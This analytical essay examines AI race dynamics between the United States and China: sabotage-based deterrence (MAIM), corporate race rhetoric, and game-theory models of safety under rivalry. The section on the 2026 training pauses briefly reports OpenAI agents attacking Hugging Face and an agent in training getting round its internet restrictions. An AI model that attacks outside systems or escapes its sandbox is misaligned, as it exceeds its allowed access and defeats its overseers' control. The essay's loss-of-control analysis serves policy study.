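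Supporters can argue that China resists limits because it still hopes to win. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. A longer lead might end that hope and make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but it might also make Beijing more desperate and raise the risk of preventive war. The nuclear precedent is weak support for the supporters' argument. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and signed the first SALT agreements to limit nuclear forces in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly comparable.

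China could also erase the lead without any concession or conflict. Distillation narrows the gap by months, and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could close it all at once. Aschenbrenner accepted that safety work in the United States would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of an American AGI. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that others can collect for distillation by 90–99%, but ChinaTalk notes that the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Security therefore has to improve before a longer pause is safe, because if a laboratory spends a year testing a powerful model before using it, thieves have that year to steal it.

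## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the world is safer if each great power can still disrupt the other's most dangerous AI projects. Supporters of an American lead, by contrast, want laboratories so secure that no rival can steal or disrupt their work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. If every state expects to be sabotaged, the paper argues, none will dare to make such a bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering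 a nuclear first strike.

The idea of using force against data centres predates MAIM. David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Refining MAIM* (2025), traces it to a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky wanted an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, whereas MAIM can begin without a treaty.

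The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage starts from the danger a rival would face if the leading country built a vastly more powerful AI. A leader that kept control of the AI could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disable an enemy's nuclear forces. If the leader lost control, the AI would threaten everybody, including the leader's allies. The rival's survival is at risk either way, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure it. The gap between the two countries alarms the rival, so if both advanced together, neither would have much reason to attack.

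Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, identify an "intelligence recursion" as the most plausible path to dominance. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems would carry out AI research and development with full autonomy, whereas today they assist human researchers. A lead of a few months could then grow into an overwhelming one, with very little human supervision of the work.

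### From spying to physical attack

A state that feared a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It could then interfere covertly, launch open cyberattacks, and eventually attack data centres or their power supply physically. After that, it could extend hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival several chances to back down, and each further step shows how seriously the attacker takes the project.

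Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence by threat of sabotage already exists, whether or not governments adopt it as policy. Intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI, and military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' systems. Frontier AI depends on data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that developers would rather spend on their models.

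Although these are good reasons to expect sabotage, Abecassis asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, notes that in most reports Chinese experts see a gradual competition, with no moment of strategic defeat approaching. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about AI and deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that strategic thinking can change fast, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their claim is therefore best read as a forecast of how governments will behave once they take superintelligence seriously.

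Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects, so they propose ways to keep that sabotage orderly. They want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, keep discussing where the limits lie, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that only extreme measures could stop them.

### How the threat compares with nuclear deterrence

MAD deters by retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on acting before a project succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model from 2025, shows why this matters. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

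V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I, a strike with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth 1,020. If the chance is only 10%, the prize has to be worth 9,100. Weapons that would survive a first strike therefore give both sides a strong reason to wait.

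In the model's AGI race, that reason disappears. A leader with an aligned AGI dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, and if the leader fails at alignment, the country that held back suffers too. MAIM tries to restore a penalty for racing by imposing it before the race ends. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether dominance would be so complete, since a country could probably protect enough of its nuclear forces to keep a credible deterrent. Both worked on the question for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

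Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics should compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, not judge it by the standards of MAD. They have a point that MAIM does not need retaliation. But a threat still has to change the other side's behaviour, and the comparison with nuclear weapons shows where that would be difficult.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
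|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the forbidden act | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Data centres are visible, but the research inside them is not |
| The red line is clear | A nuclear strike is unmistakable | AI takes over research by degrees |
| The threat is credible | Surviving weapons could devastate the attacker | Sabotage may fail, or provoke a nuclear-armed target |
| The response can stay limited | Fear of all-out war is part of the threat | The aim is to stop a project without starting a war |

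The weakest part of the case is its assumption that states can observe each other's AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be harder than MAIM's supporters admit. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) A government could hide a project or spread it over many sites. Even an open project would be hard to judge from abroad, because developers themselves cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a model's abilities can still improve well after its main training ends.

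Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but poor visibility matters more under a doctrine of pre-emption, because governments would act on what they think they see.

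A related problem with red lines is that a state can automate its research a little more each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing. In September Amodei said that AI had already begun to accelerate its own development, so the gradual part of this process seems to have started. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. They point out that American generals have suggested a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no one has tested the limit by taking down the US power grid.

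The same example counts against them on credibility. If fear of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep China from attacking American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review in making this argument, because it left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The comparison with Iran is weak because Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

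Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment but probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. He expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than end it. In the policy games he has seen, the two sides sabotaged each other and carried on.

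Even a threat of effective sabotage might not deter a state. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the RAND response to the original paper, observes that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose a government values winning at 100, and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it. Carrying on is still worth 10, while giving up is worth nothing. The threat deters only if carrying on has other drawbacks that outweigh the 10, such as a risk of war, or if giving up brings a reward worth more than 10, such as the rival's agreement to stop as well.

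Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If the most severe threats applied only to an intelligence recursion, the rival would also have a reason to choose safer methods. This seems a reasonable defence of the policy, though the effect it describes is much weaker than a standoff in which nobody dares to make a bid.

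Whether the response to sabotage stays limited depends partly on who seems to be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider them self-defence, because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor. At present, most governments regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. AI infrastructure also supports the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant as a warning could look like the start of a larger one.

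Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become "dangerously unstable". The protection against theft that Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want would therefore remove some of a frightened rival's mildest options.

### How much warning automated research would give

A gradual response takes time, and automated AI research inside a data centre may not allow much. Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish before a rival had recognised it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. Aschenbrenner's forecast of about a year falls within that range. All of these are forecasts, and because recursion would start gradually, it is hard to say when that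 period would begin.

Suppose a government needs eight weeks to detect a recursion and convince itself that the evidence is sound. It then allows four weeks each for covert interference, open cyberattack, physical attack and wider hostilities, so that its rival has time to back down at each step. The whole sequence takes 24 weeks. If the recursion lasts nine months, the government can complete every step with about 15 weeks left. If it lasts three months, only about five weeks remain after detection, which is enough for one step. The government must then choose between a mild step that may fail and a severe one that may start a war. Short warning therefore makes a limited response less likely, even when detection works.

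The threat of sabotage is meant to discourage racing, but it also gives the leading state a reason to hurry through the last and most dangerous stage of the race. As Mazarr and his colleagues point out, a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike.

Laws passed for other reasons might give a rival more warning. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would give a rival two or three more months to respond, if it could confirm that companies were complying. That would require the inspections that MAIM has not yet produced.

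### Earlier red lines or sturdier AI industries

Abecassis would fix MAIM by moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Foreign governments could see these more easily and would have longer to respond. But the world would give up or postpone some benefits of advanced AI, and threats of force might extend to chip factories. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for this change, saying that inspections could support earlier limits with a wider margin if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line.

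RAND researchers have taken the opposite approach. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its AI industry so that a first strike would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) makes a similar case for resilience, in a strategy meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

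Mazarr bases his plan on the expectation that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. If he is right, no single moment will justify an attack, and a protected AI industry should calm both sides. But if a sudden recursion is possible, a rival might fear that one was under way inside a dispersed and fortified industry. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting American AI, lists this dilemma among the problems that any deterrence policy must manage, along with keeping responses proportionate and coordinating with the private companies that own the key assets.

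### Less racing, more danger of war

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimated the chance that MAIM would work. He thought it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought it about 60% likely to take measures that would delay American AI by at least six months. If it took them, he thought Washington 60% likely to back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

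The same figures leave about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That includes cases where American companies carry on in protected data centres and cases that involve war. Delaney's estimates therefore imply that sabotage is about two-thirds as likely to end in confrontation as in American restraint.

The effect on other kinds of AI risk is also mixed. A slowdown would lower the risk of losing control if developers used the time for safety work. It would do little to stop terrorists, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of laboratory security so that rivals can monitor the work. That could also make theft easier, which would conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. A balance of power might stop one state from dominating the others, but it would not stop a government from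 using AI against its own people. Covert tampering could also cause accidents if the damaged system stayed in use.

The invented example of three pathways with risks of 4%, 3% and 2% can illustrate the tradeoff if the 4% is the risk of loss of control and the 3% is the risk of war. If the threat of sabotage cut the risk of loss of control to 2%, total risk would fall as long as the risk of war stayed below about 5%. If the risk of war instead doubled to 6%, total risk would rise from 8.7% to 9.7%.

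Hendrycks and Khoja would object to the starting figure for war. They think a race to superintelligence invites attacks anyway, and that MAIM makes them less likely by letting each side know what the other will not tolerate. If so, the comparison should be between threats that governments have discussed and attacks improvised in a panic. Talking about red lines probably helps whether or not they are right, but a public commitment to sabotage is much harder to defend while neither government can tell what is happening inside the other's data centres.

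## The case that companies, not governments, drive the race

Supporters of calmer relations, an American lead or threats of sabotage mostly assume that governments set the pace of AI or soon will. A fourth group thinks that a few companies, most of them American, set the pace by competing with each other, and that "the race with China" is partly a story these companies tell to avoid regulation.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that hardly anyone outside the West describes AI as a race for global dominance. He says the race to AGI that does exist is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), by Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, quotes *The Most Dangerous Fiction* at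 length.

This argument could be partly right. Companies might exaggerate a real threat, and competition among American firms might set the pace even if Beijing were racing too.

### How companies have used China as an argument

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim traced the history of race rhetoric in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). Lu retells much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The rhetoric started in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defence circles. The same year Sam Altman of OpenAI, seeking billions of dollars in federal funding, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

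Companies soon used China to argue against regulation as well. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website arguing that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Later that year Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly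 to the industry.

Others used the argument to sell to the armed forces. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper on deterring bids for AI dominance.

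This is good evidence that companies find the argument useful, but not that they disbelieve it. Companies also cite China in support of opposite policies, with Anthropic arguing for restrictions on chip sales and Nvidia arguing against them. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

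Officials needed little persuading that the US had to stay ahead of China in AI. According to Transformer, Biden's senior staff told reporters in private that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds the same winner-takes-all thinking among policymakers and most think tanks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a consensus in both parties that no regulation may weaken America's ability to outcompete China. Industry helped form these views, and Eric Schmidt chaired the national commission that warned of China's progress in 2021. But philanthropists worried about catastrophic risk also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. (One of these funders, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.) Company influence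 therefore doesn't fully explain why Washington adopted these views, since some of their most influential supporters wanted more regulation of AI.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Qian points out in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that the answer depends on what "AGI" and "China" mean. Chinese businesses use AGI as a buzzword, and Shanghai has an "AGI Bar" where people make fun of the hype. The Chinese term is more directly translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses rather than a finish line.

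The Chinese government's plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Its AI Plus initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread the technology through industry, strengthen the economy and ease demographic problems. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit to any of them. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing also has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a large state programme to build AGI would probably require.

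Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu, a leading Chinese start-up, had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI at all, and think AGI will need a body to act in the world.

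In April 2025 ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is racing to AGI, and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They saw none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

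Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* reports that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next in January 2026, where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and that China must master advanced chips and basic software. Amadori and colleagues add that the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI and robotics, and that Beijing reportedly warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where they might be detained or pressed for secrets. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report that people in China were starting to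 talk about superintelligence by October 2025.

Most of this fits a government that considers AI strategically important and wants a strong domestic industry, but it does not show an attempt to reach AGI first. Still, low spending is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. China might choose differently if it had more of both. Qian also suggests in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that China may pursue AGI "without looking like it".

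Qian quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who was relieved in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. Ball feared what would happen if Beijing changed its mind, because a country that starts late has to pay more to catch up. Evidence that China is not racing now is therefore little reassurance about how it would behave after a sudden American breakthrough.

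The argument that companies drive the race also applies to Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba can put pressure on American laboratories without instruction from Beijing. Chinese models are only about seven months behind on average, so an American company that fears losing its lead is responding to real competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts against the stronger claim that a rival state is making an all-out attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence.

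### What Beijing says it wants

China's official position is that humans should control AI and that every country has the right to develop it. Xi stressed human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He promised to help developing countries build their own capabilities. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

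Beijing objects to American efforts to contain Chinese technology, and WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) calls limits on chip sales "a perennial sore point". From China's point of view, Washington is trying to keep a general-purpose technology for itself while accusing others of racing.

This position suits China's interests, much as talk of a race suits American companies. China is behind and short of advanced chips, so it gains from open models and from rules against technological blockades. That does not make the position insincere. Xi raises the risks at home as well as with foreign governments, and he warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges" at the same Politburo session where he called for mastery of chips. A harder problem is that his aims of wide access and human control can conflict. Once a developer publishes a powerful model's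 weights, nobody can take them back, and wide access makes human control harder to guarantee.

American rhetoric can also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks was at the Shanghai conference in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A collection of essays from Cambridge warns more generally that the arms-race framing could be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

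### The pauses of 2026

Pauses in AI training in 2026 gave some indication of how far rivalry with China prevents companies from slowing down. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. More than 1,100 employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose title echoes Amodei's September essay.

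The US government refused to slow the AI race. In September Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. The same month he agreed with Xi to set up the incident channel, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he conceded that AI had "some bad elements", but promised to oppose "anything to control or stifle SI".

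These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition with China prevents companies from stopping. Trouble inside the laboratories prompted them, and they did not require any change in China's behaviour. But the companies gave up little by pausing. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work over the summer, neither left the other free to pull ahead. Companies can evidently stop for weeks despite the rivalry, but nobody has tested whether they would stop for six months. The letter is even weaker evidence that they would, because signing it is far easier than delaying a product, and most of those who signed do not decide when their company trains a model.

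Washington's refusal also counts against the view that calmer relations should come first. Even in a year of three summits, Trump resisted guardrails and cited America's lead as his reason, as one would expect if talk of a race served domestic purposes. But one year is a weak test, because the two governments were still in dispute over chips and Taiwan, and friendlier summits may not have reduced either's fear of the other's AI.

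Rivalry with China may matter most by keeping Washington from passing laws that would slow the race. American AI labs are so closely matched that a long pause would require a law or an agreement binding them all. When the government cites China as a reason to reject such a law, it leaves each company under pressure from its competitors.

### What companies need from the state

Critics of the view that companies drive the race reply that companies' freedom depends on government support, which rivalry helps to justify. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the supposed arms race with China "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them state patronage. Trump officials often cite a race to explain their push for more energy production, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. The AI Action Plan promises to remove regulatory barriers, speed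 up the construction of AI infrastructure and buy more AI for the government, especially the military.

Direct military spending is a small part of this support. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, up from about $800 million in 2021, which is less than 1% of the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres. Washington helps the industry much more by making data centres easier to build and by regulating the industry lightly. This partly supports the reply, because no company can supply by itself all the land, electricity and permits that data centres need.

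The government might also keep supporting AI companies without believing in AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, as Trump's AI czar, said that winning the race meant having the world run on American technology instead of China's. This is a contest for markets, and China does compete in it. A government that wanted only to win customers would still have reason to help its companies expand and to resist rules that slowed them down.

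Rivalry with China might matter even if commerce causes most of AI developers' haste, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that haste totals 10 points, with 8 due to competition among companies and 2 due directly to fear of China. A safety law would remove 5 of the 8 points, and Congress has a 20% chance of passing it if relations are tense and a 50% chance if they are calm. Calmer relations would then reduce haste by 3.5 points on average, which includes the 2 points due directly to fear of China and 1.5 more because the law would be more likely to pass.

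The extra 1.5 points depend on the China argument stopping laws, which is hard to establish. Companies used the argument in the campaign against SB 1047, but that does not prove it decided the outcome. If they could defeat a safety law just as easily by warning about jobs and growth, calmer relations would remove only the 2 points, and most of the haste would remain until Congress regulated the companies despite those warnings.

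## Does hostility make developers take more risk?

Commerce may explain most of the haste in AI development, but fear of a foreign rival could still make developers less careful. Researchers can't test this with an experiment, so they use game theory to work out what rational competitors would do. Most of their models describe one race with one winner. The models represent hostility as a number, so researchers can see what happens when only the hostility changes.

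### How much safety a leader can afford

Much of the later work draws on a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

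A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e = 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It therefore compares two values:

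undercutting the leader = s − Δ

conceding the race = s × (1 − e)

Conceding is at least as good as long as s × e is no more than Δ. The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/e, or complete safety if that number is above 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

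The formula partly supports both the case for calmer relations and the case for an American lead. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, either halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.4. But if the two teams are exactly level, the leader's safety is zero unless enmity is also zero, so a small reduction in enmity makes no difference. This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, with no role for luck.

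Extra teams usually increase the risk, because a close second becomes more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formula for average risk gives 67% with two teams and 83% with five. At enmity of 0.5, the figures are 42% and 67%. One exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

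Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risk when they have more information. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But when enmity is low and cutting corners strongly affects who wins, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own. Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could therefore calm a race or speed it up, depending on how close the rival is.

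Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, which does not fit an industry where the leader's closest competitors are other American companies. If enmity differs, the leader has to discourage each follower separately, and its safety can be no higher than the lowest limit that results. Suppose an American competitor is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese one is 0.3 behind with enmity of 1. The American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.5 and the Chinese one limits it to 0.3, so the leader chooses 0.3. If better relations with China lower that enmity to 0.5, the Chinese limit rises to 0.6, but the American competitor still limits safety to 0.5. Diplomacy has then cut the risk of disaster from 70% to 50%, and any further reduction requires an agreement or a law at home.

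Enmity in this model depends on what the loser expects to lose as well as on any hatred, so sharing the prize can reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the companies think this use of the money is 20% as bad as a disaster. This has the same effect as reducing enmity by 44%. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. However, a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise, and a state with superintelligence would be harder to hold to a promise than a company.

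### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so at the greatest hostility in their model, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. Katzke and Futerman think informed governments would fear a race much more than Armstrong and colleagues assume. They give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one state races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0.

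These payoffs describe a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a government does better by holding back if its rival does too. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used to argue against racing, that chance would have to be more than one in three. Neither pair of researchers measured its payoffs, so the difference mainly shows how much the threshold depends on the payoffs chosen.

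Katzke and Futerman also describe how a rational government could accept a terrible risk. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. The decision could be reversed if the United States trusted China more and put that chance below 10%, or if it became less hostile and considered Chinese domination less than half as bad as human extinction (assuming China would keep control).

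Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a race is one kind of dilemma or the other. Their preprint has four variables:

- Δ, the leader's advantage in capability;
- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- C, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- σ, technological uncertainty, which determines how far a lead or a shortcut improves the odds of winning.

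Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of disasters of this size. "Pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, because one state still wins even when both pause.

Let s be the safety of racing (0.85) and q the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The speed gained by racing enters as B = (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

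C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ s × W/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

Take two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses wins 81.8% of the time. Pausing is therefore worth 0.5 and racing 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), and the two are equal when C is about 1.59. The formulas give these thresholds for equal states:

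| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.81 | C above 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, although they would do better if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and when the states are equals, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds, in the world called Trust, each state does best to match the other. Above the second threshold, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do. In the fourth world, Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races.

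A smaller winner's advantage (W) can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), equal states face the first when W is 1 and the second when W is 0.7. A smaller advantage also reduces the trust they need. At C = 3 and W = 1, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. At W = 0.7, the threshold falls to 23%. This is the clearest way better relations might help without either government trusting the other more.

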